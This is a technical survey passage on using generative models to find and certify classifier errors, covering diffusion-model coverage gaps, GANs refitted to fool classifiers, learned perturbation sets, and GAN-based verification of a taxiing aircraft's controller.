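Inversion error can also be measured for a single image. Sharma and Namboodiri argue that a generator that can rebuild every real image perfectly has captured all the modes, but that a mode it rebuilds well may still rarely appear in random samples. A normalizing flow like that of Lau and colleagues has a code for every image, so perfect reconstruction is no evidence that it has captured the modes. Researchers who have pairs of related real inputs can test directly whether a search set built from the first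 input in each pair contains the second, as Wong and Kolter do.

Another test is to train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. Low accuracy in a class suggests that the generated examples lack some of that class's variety, although poor image quality would also lower accuracy. Average accuracy is again too coarse to reveal a small missing group. In the worked example, misclassifying every image in the missing group would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

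### What diffusion models leave out

Diffusion models cover their data better than most earlier generators, but Farnia and colleagues found that the models' outputs are still less varied than real images. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, the Vendi score, which measures variety, was 513 for real images, 344 for StyleGAN-XL, the highest-scoring generator, and 295 for a latent diffusion model. The generators also scored lower than real images with other feature networks. Part of the cause may be that a finite training set is less varied than the full distribution. When Farnia and colleagues trained StyleGAN-XL and diffusion models on smaller subsets, the models' outputs became less varied.

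*CADMA* (2026) also ranks diffusion models highest for coverage overall, and reports that some faster generators appear to lose variety. On the faces, Efficient-VDVAE, a large VAE, produced the most realistic samples but covered the data much less well than the latent diffusion model. In the comparison by Farnia and colleagues, Efficient-VDVAE had a Vendi score of 153, the lowest of the generators compared. This is more evidence that likelihood-based training doesn't guarantee varied samples.

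Image generators are particularly weak on rare classes. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) used an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 in which "worm", for instance, has only five training images. For rare classes, a standard diffusion model tended to produce near-copies of its training images. Although the generator includes these classes, a search of its codes would mostly retest the few images it was trained on.

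Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for omissions without choosing the categories in advance. They generated a counterpart to each real image from its caption, and described both images with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses an image's features as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. Theirs had 32,000 entries, which they treat as visual concepts. For each concept $k$, they compared its average strength $\xi_k$ in generated images $x'$ and real images $x$:

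$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the averages match. They call a concept suppressed if the result is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

Across four models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, the suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds and palm trees. A fixed list of object classes would probably omit details like these. But a low value means only that a concept is much weaker or rarer in the generated images than in the real ones, so a search that can also change the prompt might still produce a bird feeder.

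The settings of a diffusion model also affect its variety. Most text-to-image systems use classifier-free guidance to make the image follow the prompt $c$ more closely. At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise with the prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, c)$, and without it, $\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

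With $w = 1$ there is no exaggeration. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested values of 1, 3.5 and 7 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They generated 256 images per prompt and used an automatic evaluator to score how well each image matched the prompt. With a single draw, $w = 7$ did best. When they kept the best of several draws, $w = 3.5$ soon overtook $w = 7$, and with enough draws $w = 1$ did too. Strong guidance increased both the number of prompts on which the model succeeded reliably and the number on which all 256 draws failed.

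The ranking can reverse when there are more draws. Suppose that strong guidance succeeds 90% of the time on 70% of prompts and never on the rest, while weak guidance succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt. With one draw per prompt, the success rates are 63% for strong guidance and 30% for weak. With ten draws, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70% for strong guidance and 97% for weak. A worst-case search resembles the ten-draw case, because it can try many codes and needs only one that exposes an error.

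Wang and colleagues do not conclude that guidance is harmful. Very strong guidance also distorts images, so the evaluator may have rejected some images because they were distorted. Their measure includes variety only to the extent that it helps satisfy a prompt, and it involves no comparison with real photographs.

They found a similar pattern in distilled models, which learn to imitate a slower diffusion model in far fewer steps. They compared five distilled models with the originals on four benchmarks. With one draw, the distilled model was ahead in all 20 comparisons, but the original overtook it within 256 draws in 16 of them. For three prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled version both always got right, the original's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times further apart in feature space than the distilled model's.

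The training objective seems to affect variety in distilled models, as it does in GANs. In a comparison of models distilled from the same original, training to match the original's output distribution reduced variety, while training to follow its denoising path preserved variety better. Objectives that match the output distribution commonly minimise the reverse KL divergence. Distilled models are useful to an attacker because they are faster, and the attacker has to run the generator many times and may need gradients through every step. However, a search using some distilled models will probably miss more of the classifier's errors than one using the slower models they replace.

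## Refitting the generator to the classifier under test

A search over latent codes tests a classifier only on images that the generator can already produce. To find out how many errors this misses, one can let the search change the generator's weights as well. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) did this with GANs. Adversarial training soon defeated an attack that used a fixed GAN, but it did not stop an attack that refitted the GAN to the classifier in every round.

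In the line example, a generator whose codes start at 0.25 never exposes the errors that $\text{sign}(x_1 - 0.2 + 10x_2)$ makes between 0 and 0.2. If the generator's weights can change, it can learn to produce (0.1, 0), which is a genuine error. But it can also learn to produce (0.5, −0.05), which is off the line, or (−0.1, 0), whose correct label is negative. The classifier labels all three points negative, so an automatic count would treat them all as errors.

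### Rewarding a GAN for fooling the classifier

Dunn and colleagues first train a class-conditional GAN in the normal way. Its generator receives a code and an intended label $y$, and produces an image $\hat x$. They then continue training with a second loss, while the classifier under test stays fixed:

$$l_{\text{attack}} = f(\hat x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(\hat x)_c$$

Here $f(\hat x)_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. The loss is positive when the classifier gives the intended label and negative when it gives another. For a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong label $t$, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for $t$.

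The GAN's ordinary loss alone has to keep the images realistic and make them show the intended class, since nothing else ties an image to a real one or to a starting code. Song and colleagues required adversarial examples to look realistic, but Dunn and colleagues accepted any image with a recognisable class.

Once the GAN is refitted, a single pass through the generator produces a candidate image. Dunn and colleagues report that this is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the latent search of Song and colleagues, not counting the time spent refitting.

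### Why the two losses conflict

Simply adding the two losses and training from random weights did not work. To see why, Dunn and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients:

$$\frac{\nabla l_{\text{ordinary}} \cdot \nabla l_{\text{attack}}}{\|\nabla l_{\text{ordinary}}\|\,\|\nabla l_{\text{attack}}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For random gradients in a network of this size, it would rarely be more than 0.001 from zero. During training it moved towards −1.

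The gradients of the attack loss and the discriminator loss oppose each other, which suggests that changing an image to fool the classifier tends to make it less realistic. In the line example, the classifier's score falls ten times as fast when a point moves down off the line as when it moves along it. The attack loss therefore pushes the generator mainly off the line, and the discriminator pushes it back. Some of this opposition would arise anyway, because training on a sum of two losses can only settle where their gradients cancel.

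The conflict was much weaker when they started from a pretrained GAN, which already produces realistic images. They also replaced the sum with a product:

$$s(l_{\text{ordinary}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $s$ has a slope of 1 while the classifier is right, but it flattens once the classifier is wrong. If the wrong class leads by 5, the slope is only $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Making the error more confident then barely changes $s$, so the ordinary loss mostly determines the generator's updates.

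Even so, the attack loss dominated. Nearly all the images soon fooled the classifier, but they looked noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore chose randomly between the combined loss and the ordinary GAN loss at each step, using the combined loss 10% of the time in the main experiments. Raising this share, which they call the attack rate, makes more images fool the classifier but makes the images less realistic.

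### What people saw in the images

The main target was an MNIST classifier by Wong and Kolter with certificates for 94.2% of test images, the same share as the stronger of the two certified classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked. Human judges saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it, compared with 88.8% for Song and colleagues. Against an ordinary network, the figure was 90%.

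Judges also had to pick out the generated image from a set of ten. They failed half the time, and would have failed 90% of the time if the imitations had been perfect.

As a control, Dunn and colleagues generated images with the same GAN before refitting. Far fewer of these fooled the certified classifier, and judges saw the intended digit in only 66% of those that did. Refitting therefore raised the success rate, but it probably also produced more images that fool the classifier without showing the intended digit. If, for example, 2% of the original GAN's images and 80% of the refitted GAN's images fool the classifier, the share of all generated images that do so without showing the intended digit rises from 0.7% to 16%.

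Dunn and colleagues ran five other classifiers on about 20,000 digits that the refitted GAN had made to fool the certified network. Four labeled between 9% and 20% of the images as something other than the intended digit, and the fifth did so for 61%. As with Song and colleagues' digits, this suggests that most of the errors were faults of the attacked network.

For targeted attacks, they refitted a separate GAN for each wrong answer. They generated images until they had 200 for each pair of intended digit and wrong answer, or 100 seconds had passed. They found no 0 that the classifier labelled as a 1. The classifier may never mistake a 0 for a 1, or the ordinary GAN loss may have kept the generator away from the strange 0s that would have fooled the classifier. We can't tell which explanation is right from a failed search, even when the generator is free to change.

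### Fixed and refitted GANs under adversarial training

For the central comparison, Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier using Mądry and colleagues' MNIST design. At the start of each round, they reset the GAN to its pretrained state and refitted it to the current classifier for 5,000 steps. They then added 80,000 images from the GAN to a growing pool and trained the classifier on the pool until it classified almost all the images correctly.

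In the first few rounds, refitting the GAN raised the share of generated images that fooled the classifier to over 80%. It still did so after 30 rounds, when the classifier had trained on more than two million generated images.

They also trained the same kind of classifier against Song and colleagues' latent search, which does not change the GAN's weights. The attack stopped working within 300 training steps.

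Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, also trained classifiers on images from this latent search. On MNIST, accuracy on such images rose from 13% to 85%, with similar gains on SVHN and CelebA. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. They do not say whether they ran the search again on the retrained classifiers. If they reused images made against the original classifiers, their test was easier than Dunn and colleagues' test.

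These results suggest that the classifier's apparent robustness was partly exhaustion of the search set. Let $R_w$ be the range of a generator with weights $w$, and $w_0$ the weights after pretraining. The fixed search looks for the highest loss in $R_{w_0}$, while refitting also allows other weights:

$$\max_{x \in R_{w_0}} L(f(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{w}\,\max_{x \in R_w} L(f(x), y)$$

Adversarial training can make the left side small by teaching the classifier the images in one range, without doing much about the right side.

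However, the comparison is not a clean test of this explanation, because the two attacks used different GANs and the classifiers were trained on very different schedules. A better control would have searched the codes of Dunn and colleagues' GAN without refitting it, using the same number of rounds and images.

### New coverage or unreal images

The refitted GAN may also have found its new errors by generating images unlike the real data. In the 30-round experiment, Dunn and colleagues used an attack rate of 40% instead of 10%, which favours fooling the classifier over realism. They did not have people label these images, so the 80% reported after 30 rounds counts every image that fooled the classifier. The 80% of images that people confirmed comes from the earlier experiment.

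Unreal images could also have damaged the classifier. If 16% of the pool did not show the intended digit, as in the example above, the classifier would have trained on nearly 400,000 wrong labels. It might then have made new mistakes for the next GAN to find. Dunn and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on real digits after the 30 rounds, which would have helped to detect such damage.

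The loss of realism was plain on ImageNet, where Dunn and colleagues refitted a pretrained BigGAN. Within 40 steps, over 99% of its images fooled the classifier. When the goal was a specific wrong label, such as "tabby cat", it typically took about 100 steps for more than 10% of images to get that label. But BigGAN's Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12, about the level of the best GANs in mid-2017. The score is high when another network confidently recognises a single class in each image and the classes vary across images. Images that fool one classifier may also confuse the network used for scoring, so the fall may overstate how much worse the images look to people. Dunn and colleagues speculate that much longer refitting would restore some of the realism.

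A generator can learn to produce the artificial noise of pixel-space attacks. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained a diffusion model on MNIST digits that such an attack had altered. The attacked classifier labeled 93.6% of the model's images as a digit other than the one requested.

The exhaustion argument can hold even if most of the late images are invalid. A few clear digits that the fixed GAN couldn't draw and the classifier got wrong would be enough to show that the fixed search had missed errors. Given how many images people confirmed in the first experiment, there were probably some, but how many real errors the fixed search missed is still unknown.

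Human labels for images from the later rounds would show whether the digits were readable, but a readable digit might still be unlike anything people write. To test whether refitting helps the GAN cover more real digits, one could select real digits that neither the GAN nor the classifier has seen and that the classifier gets wrong, then measure how closely the GAN can reproduce them before and after refitting. In the line example, extending the generator to (0.1, 0) brings it closer to the real inputs that the classifier gets wrong, while moving it down to (0.5, −0.05) does not. One could also train a classifier on the new images and check whether it makes fewer errors on real ones.

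### AT-GAN and staying close to the original

AT-GAN, the attack that Wang and colleagues developed independently, tries to keep a refitted generator realistic by limiting how far its images may move. It makes a copy of a pretrained generator, $G_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the copy, $G_{\text{att}}$, to reduce

$$\alpha\, L_a + \beta\, \|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{att}}(z,y)\|_2$$

The first term, $L_a$, is small when the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer. The second is small when both generators produce nearly the same image from the same code and label, apart from a little random noise $\rho$. This stage does not use the discriminator.

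The table gives the percentage of images that fooled one classifier on each of the three datasets. All three classifiers had been adversarially trained on projected gradient descent attacks.

| Dataset | Projected gradient descent | Latent search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.9 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30.2 | 82.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 11.4 | 89.8 | 99.6 |

These figures assume that every image still shows the intended class. Wang and colleagues support this with sample pictures and plots of how the images cluster, not with human labels. They also argue, incorrectly, that if the two generators' images are always close, their distributions must be nearly the same. If one generator produces $(z, 0)$ and its copy produces $(z, -0.1)$, their outputs are never more than 0.1 apart, but they have no points in common. This small shift off the line is also enough to fool the classifier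 $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$.

AT-GAN may therefore have partly learned to add pixel noise. But small pixel changes can't fully explain its success, since these networks resisted most of the direct attacks that used them. Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty also stops the generator from producing anything really new, which limits how well it can get around a defence. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers on AT-GAN's own images, so their results do not test the exhaustion argument.

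Diffusion models allow similar attacks. *TRAIL* (2025) refits a diffusion model's weights to each image, using one loss to fool the classifier and another to keep the result close to the original. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (Beerens and Higham, 2025) instead limits how far Stable Diffusion's weights can move. A classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell from 90% to 3% for tench, a kind of fish, but only from 100% to 98% for French horns.

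### Widening the search without changing the weights

Later work has also sought more variety from a generator without changing its weights. Poursaeed and colleagues changed the inputs to small groups of StyleGAN's layers, with some changes affecting a picture's layout and others its colours. To avoid unrealistic images, they kept only those that fooled the classifier within ten steps. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, the majority vote of human judges matched the intended label for 99.2% of the attack images.

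Training on such images raised accuracy under the same attack from 0% to 78.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. Exhaustion could again explain part of the first gain. But the classifier also averaged 42% accuracy against four kinds of attack it had not trained on. A classifier trained adversarially in pixel space averaged 13% against the kinds that were new to it. A two-class version of the first classifier improved from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs of cars and cats, which came from outside its training data.

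Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, 2024) kept a text-to-image model fixed and adjusted its prompt to increase the loss of the model under test. Some searches produced images that no longer matched their labels, such as a giraffe image with an elephant added. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate distances in photographs of rooms. Training on images from the adjusted prompts reduced its error on corrupted photographs from 4.93 to 4.36, while training on images from random prompts gave an error of 4.96.

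They then compared one round of searching and training with eight rounds that used the same total number of prompts. Both ended with about the same error on the corrupted photographs. In the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, the attack kept succeeding for 30 rounds. The two findings are compatible because a search can keep finding new errors even when training on them does little to improve accuracy on a particular test set.

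A test with photographs of birds supports this. The training images showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the test set contained every combination. The adversarial prompts produced images that fooled the classifier but looked unlike the test images. When Yeo and colleagues generated many images, training on the adversarial ones worked less well than training on images from the simple prompt "nature". Results improved when they also steered the adversarial prompts towards a description of the test images.

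Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, look for images that make the classifier uncertain rather than wrong. They generate new ones whenever its accuracy on real validation images stops improving. With an eighth as many generated images as earlier work, they achieved better accuracy on ImageNet. The real images provide a check that the attack success rates of Dunn and colleagues lack.

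An attacker that keeps adapting can also become less varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained two language models against each other, and the attacker converged on a narrow set of approaches, which may be why the defender remained weak against some other kinds of attack. Dunn and colleagues reset the GAN before every round, which may reduce this risk because each search starts again with the variety of the pretrained generator. But the GAN can still drop modes during its 5,000 steps of refitting, and a high success rate would not reveal this.

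## Learned sets of changes and a test of what they contain

Wong and Kolter's test measures how closely a generator can reproduce real inputs, which an attack's success rate does not. Their method needs pairs of an input and a changed version of it, such as two photographs of the same room under different lights. A generator learns the changes from most of the pairs, and the test checks how closely it can reproduce the unseen changes in the rest.

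### Learning changes from pairs

The generator $g$ takes an input $x$ and a code $z$, and returns a changed version of $x$. The search set, which Wong and Kolter call a learned perturbation set, is

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The generator receives the image itself, so the code only has to describe the change, such as different lighting. Wong and Kolter report that this avoids the blur typical of VAEs.

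They use a conditional VAE, which consists of three networks. The encoder receives both images of a pair, $x$ and the changed version $\tilde x$, and returns a cloud of codes $q$. The prior network receives only $x$ and returns a cloud $p$ of codes for changes that $x$ might undergo. The decoder is the generator $g$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(\tilde x \mid z, x)\big] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

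The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, as in an ordinary VAE. The second penalises an encoder cloud for differing from the prior network's cloud, whereas an ordinary VAE compares it with a standard bell curve. After training, one can discard the encoder and search around the centre of the prior network's cloud. In the definition of $\mathcal{S}(x)$, $\|z\|$ is the distance from that centre, measured in units of the cloud's width in each direction.

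To choose the radius $\varepsilon$, Wong and Kolter run the encoder on validation pairs and take the smallest ball that includes the centre of every encoder cloud. They prefer to make the set too large, because a set that is too small understates what an attacker could do.

### Two properties of a good set

The necessary subset property concerns whether the set contains the real change. It holds for a pair $(x, \tilde x)$ with error $\delta$ if

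$$\text{some } x' \in \mathcal{S}(x) \text{ satisfies } d(x', \tilde x) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the mean squared difference between pixels. In the line example, a generator whose codes start at 0.25 gets no closer than 0.15 to the real input (0.1, 0). This test would expose the gap even if nobody knew which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

The sufficient likelihood property concerns how readily random codes produce the real change:

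$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\varepsilon}\big[p(\tilde x \mid z, x)\big] \ge \lambda$$

Here $p_\varepsilon$ is the prior network's distribution truncated at radius $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ is the required level, and the density $p(\tilde x \mid z, x)$ increases as $g(z,x)$ gets closer to $\tilde x$. Training on random changes depends on this property more than a worst-case search does.

To measure the necessary subset property on a held-out pair, Wong and Kolter start from the centre of the encoder's cloud, or from the nearest point of the ball if the centre lies outside it. They take 50 gradient steps to bring the generated image closer to $\tilde x$. The remaining difference is the approximation error. If the search misses the best code, it overestimates this error and makes the set look worse than it is. For sufficient likelihood, they draw five random codes and average the differences.

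### What the theorem guarantees

Wong and Kolter prove that good training leads to the necessary subset property. Let $E$ be the average squared error when the decoder rebuilds $\tilde x$ from the encoder's cloud, and let $K$ be the KL divergence between the encoder's cloud and the prior network's. Then some code within

$$\varepsilon = B\,r + \sqrt{2K}$$

of the prior network's centre gives an image whose squared distance from $\tilde x$ is at most $E/(1-\alpha)$. Here $r$ is the radius of a ball that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard bell-shaped cloud, and $B$ is a factor of at least 1 that approaches 1 as $K$ shrinks.

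In the proof, the central half of the encoder's cloud ($\alpha = 0.5$) must contain at least one code with an error of $2E$ or less, because otherwise the average over the whole cloud would exceed $E$. The KL divergence limits how far the cloud can lie from the prior network's centre and how much wider it can be than the prior, so it also limits how far that code can be from that centre.

The condition is therefore that both $E$ and $K$ are small for the pair in question. Low averages over the training pairs don't ensure this for a new pair.

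The theorem also needs a larger ball than the experiments used. For the lighting photographs, codes have 256 numbers, so half of a standard Gaussian cloud lies within a distance of about 16 from its centre. The average $K$ on test pairs was 65.8, which adds 11.5 to the required radius. The theorem therefore requires a radius of at least 27.5, but Wong and Kolter's set has a radius of 17. The theorem helps to explain why this kind of training works, but the evidence that their sets contain the real changes comes from the measured errors.

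A second theorem gives a similar bound for random codes, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Neither theorem limits what else the set contains. At the full radius of 17, the worst-case lighting began to cast dark shadows that hid parts of the objects, and no one has checked whether a real lamp could produce them.

### Digits, corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter tested the method on three kinds of change. For MNIST, they rotated digits by up to 45 degrees, resized them and moved them around a larger frame. For CIFAR10, they used 12 artificial corruptions at the highest severity, including snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression. For lighting, they used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lighting conditions. The table gives average errors on test pairs.

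| Change | Closest image found in the set | Random image from the set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST transformations | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR10 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Real lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The closest image in the set was five to eight times nearer to the real one than a random member was. One changed version of each MNIST digit was enough training data to reach this accuracy. But the method largely failed to learn pixel noise of up to 0.3, which has no pattern for a network to learn. For this noise, the closest image had an error of at least 0.25, compared with 0.32 for a random one.

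An error of 0.005 is small but not negligible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07, or about 18 of 255 brightness levels. Pixel-space attacks on CIFAR10 often succeed by changing pixels by no more than 8 levels. A classifier could therefore misclassify the real corrupted image even if it classifies the closest generated image correctly.

Wong and Kolter then trained CIFAR10 classifiers on these sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The new corruptions are three kinds that were not used to train the generator or the classifiers. The last two columns come from a worst-case search of the learned set.

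| Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | New corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Original corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random images from the set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst-case images from the set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on generated corruptions worked better than training on the corrupted images the generator had learned from. Searching for the worst case raised robustness at the larger radius by 12 points over random sampling, but changed accuracy on the other three kinds of test by at most 0.3 points. If on-manifold robustness and generalization were the same thing, accuracy on those tests should have risen too. Some of the 12 points may come from fitting to this particular generator, since the same set supplied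 both the training and the test images.

For lighting, the task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper.

| Training | Real lighting | Worst case, radius 7.35 | Worst case, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs under all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random generated lighting | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst-case generated lighting | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

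Here, training on the real photographs gave the best accuracy under real lighting. Worst-case training was eight points more accurate at the full radius but 3.5 points less accurate on the real test photographs, so the choice between them depends on how much the worst case matters.

### Certificates over a learned set

A search may miss errors, so Wong and Kolter also certified classifiers with randomized smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to the code many times, generates an image each time and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p$, no change to the code shorter than

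$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 1.22$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 2.8. Wong and Kolter estimated $p$ from 10,000 generated images, which leaves a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate for each input.

On CIFAR10, the classifier with $\sigma = 1.22$ was certifiably correct on 66.1% of test images at radius 2.7. With more noise, 39.4% had certificates at radius 3.9, but ordinary accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.7%. No image had a certificate at radius 10.2. For lighting, 12.4% of pixels had certificates at radius 7.35, which covers about half of the lighting changes. These guarantees apply to images from the generator, so they cover a real photograph only if the generator can reproduce it.

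### What the average error can hide

An average error of 0.006 doesn't rule out a few serious omissions. If 990 of 1,000 test pairs have an error of 0.004 and the other ten have an error of 0.2, the average is still 0.006. The method gives an error for every pair, so it would be easy to report the largest errors or the average for each kind of change.

A smaller radius can exclude whole kinds of CIFAR10 corruption, because each kind tends to lie within its own range of distances from the centre of the code space. A radius of 5 includes all the motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, fog and frost. Wong and Kolter measured the error of 0.005 at radius 28, but their robustness results go no further than radius 10.2. The 66.1% accuracy at radius 3.9 is therefore little evidence of accuracy on snow, even though the full set reproduces snow well.

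The test also covers only the kinds of change that appear in the collected pairs. If no pair shows a wet lens, the generator will probably not learn that change, and the held-out pairs won't reveal the omission. Wong and Kolter used their three new corruptions to test classifiers. They could also have measured how closely the learned set could reproduce those corruptions, which would have shown how far it extends beyond its training data.

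### Two datasets instead of pairs

Pairs can be hard to get, because they may require the same street in sunshine and in snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only a collection of sunny photographs and a separate collection of snowy ones. They train a "model of natural variation" $G(x, v)$, which adds snow to the image $x$ in a manner and amount set by the code $v$. The classifier then trains on the worst result:

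$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{v \in V} L\big(f_\theta(G(x,v)),\, y\big)$$

If $G(x,v) = x + v$ and $V$ is a norm ball, this is ordinary pixel-space adversarial training. If $G$ rotates the image by the angle $v$, nobody has to learn anything from data. For snow there is no such formula, so Robey and colleagues look for a $G$ that makes the sunny collection, as a whole, resemble the snowy one. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ as the two distributions of images and $P_V$ as the distribution of random codes, they minimise

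$$d\big(P_B,\; G_\#(P_A \times P_V)\big)$$

where $G_\#(P_A \times P_V)$ is the distribution of images that $G$ makes from random sunny photographs and random codes.

They use MUNIT, an image translation system that combines autoencoders with GANs. MUNIT encodes an image's content separately from features such as the weather, so those features can be varied while the content stays the same. The code $v$ for these features usually has eight numbers. To find a bad case, one version of the training method tries several random codes and keeps those with the highest loss, while another uses the gradient to increase the loss.

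Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as snow and fog to ImageNet photographs. Across several comparisons, their methods were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the baselines, but they had an advantage because $G$ supplied information about the kind of change in the test. Robey and colleagues also found that a model of variation learned on one dataset could help on another, which makes learning such models more practical.

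The approach assumes that $G$ keeps the label, but matching two collections cannot guarantee this. Suppose both collections are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. Leaving every point where it is matches the collections perfectly, but so does replacing each $x_1$ by $-x_1$, which reverses every label. A few pairs would distinguish these two maps. MUNIT's separate code for content makes such swaps less likely on photographs but does not rule them out.

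Without pairs, one also can't directly measure whether $G$ reproduces the snowy version of a particular street. The GANs in MUNIT may fail to generate some kinds of snow, and scores that compare whole collections of images could easily fail to detect that a rare kind is missing. The split between content and style in Gowal and colleagues' work with StyleGAN has the same weakness.

### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

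Generators can also make formal verification possible. A verification tool can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given region, but someone has to define that region. For a network that steers by camera, nobody can write down which pixel values look like a runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used a GAN to define the region. The controller steers an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network takes an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$. A rule then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$. The images come from a camera on the aircraft's wing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11.

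The GAN's generator produces an image from the true $p$ and $\theta$ and a code of two numbers. The code is meant to capture what else can vary, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues connected the generator to the controller, creating one network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. Verification tools can handle four inputs far more easily than 128 pixels.

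They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the tool found the lowest and highest steering angles that any allowed code could cause. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps starting there leads off the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it has too little time to turn.

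This proof is stronger than a failed search for errors because it covers every image the generator can produce from the allowed codes, even if the code changes arbitrarily from one moment to the next. But it leaves out 36% of the code space. Images from the edge of that space had visible faults, so Katz and colleagues limited each of the code's two numbers to the range −0.8 to 0.8, rather than −1 to 1.

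### Checking the GAN against camera images

To find out what the GAN might leave out, Katz and colleagues took each image $o_i$ with its known position and heading $s_i$, and calculated its distance from the closest generated image:

$$\min_{z}\, \|G(z, s_i) - o_i\|_2$$

This resembles Wong and Kolter's approximation error. Because the code has only two numbers, a verification tool can solve the problem almost exactly, so a large distance means the generator cannot produce the image. Gradient search could not establish this for large image GANs.

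The check revealed a serious omission in one generator. Verification required a small, simple network, but when Katz and colleagues trained one directly as a GAN, it produced only views between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof over its images would not have covered the dashes. They then trained a larger GAN and taught the small network to copy its outputs. The copy came much closer to the camera images, and in its worst match the angle of the runway's edge was slightly off. They also report the whole distribution of distances, which shows single misses that an average would hide.

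However, they calculated these distances on the GAN's own training images, all from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so the results don't show how well the GAN covers new images, real photographs or other weather. Even a close match doesn't extend the proof to the camera image itself, because the small remaining difference might change the controller's response. Katz and colleagues suggest adding small pixel changes to the verified set in future work, which would help with this.

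### Larger proofs and better image models

Later work made the proofs tighter. At every step, Katz and colleagues enclosed the aircraft's possible states in a rectangle and counted every cell the rectangle touched, so the overestimates accumulated. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which the states possible after two steps would fill less than three cells, but the earlier method counts nine.

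Cai and colleagues instead treat the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one network, and join several steps before returning to the grid. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final region was 175% larger than theirs. They also verified parts of an emergency braking system for cars, where the older method could not prove any starting state safe. They acknowledge that a proof over GAN images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

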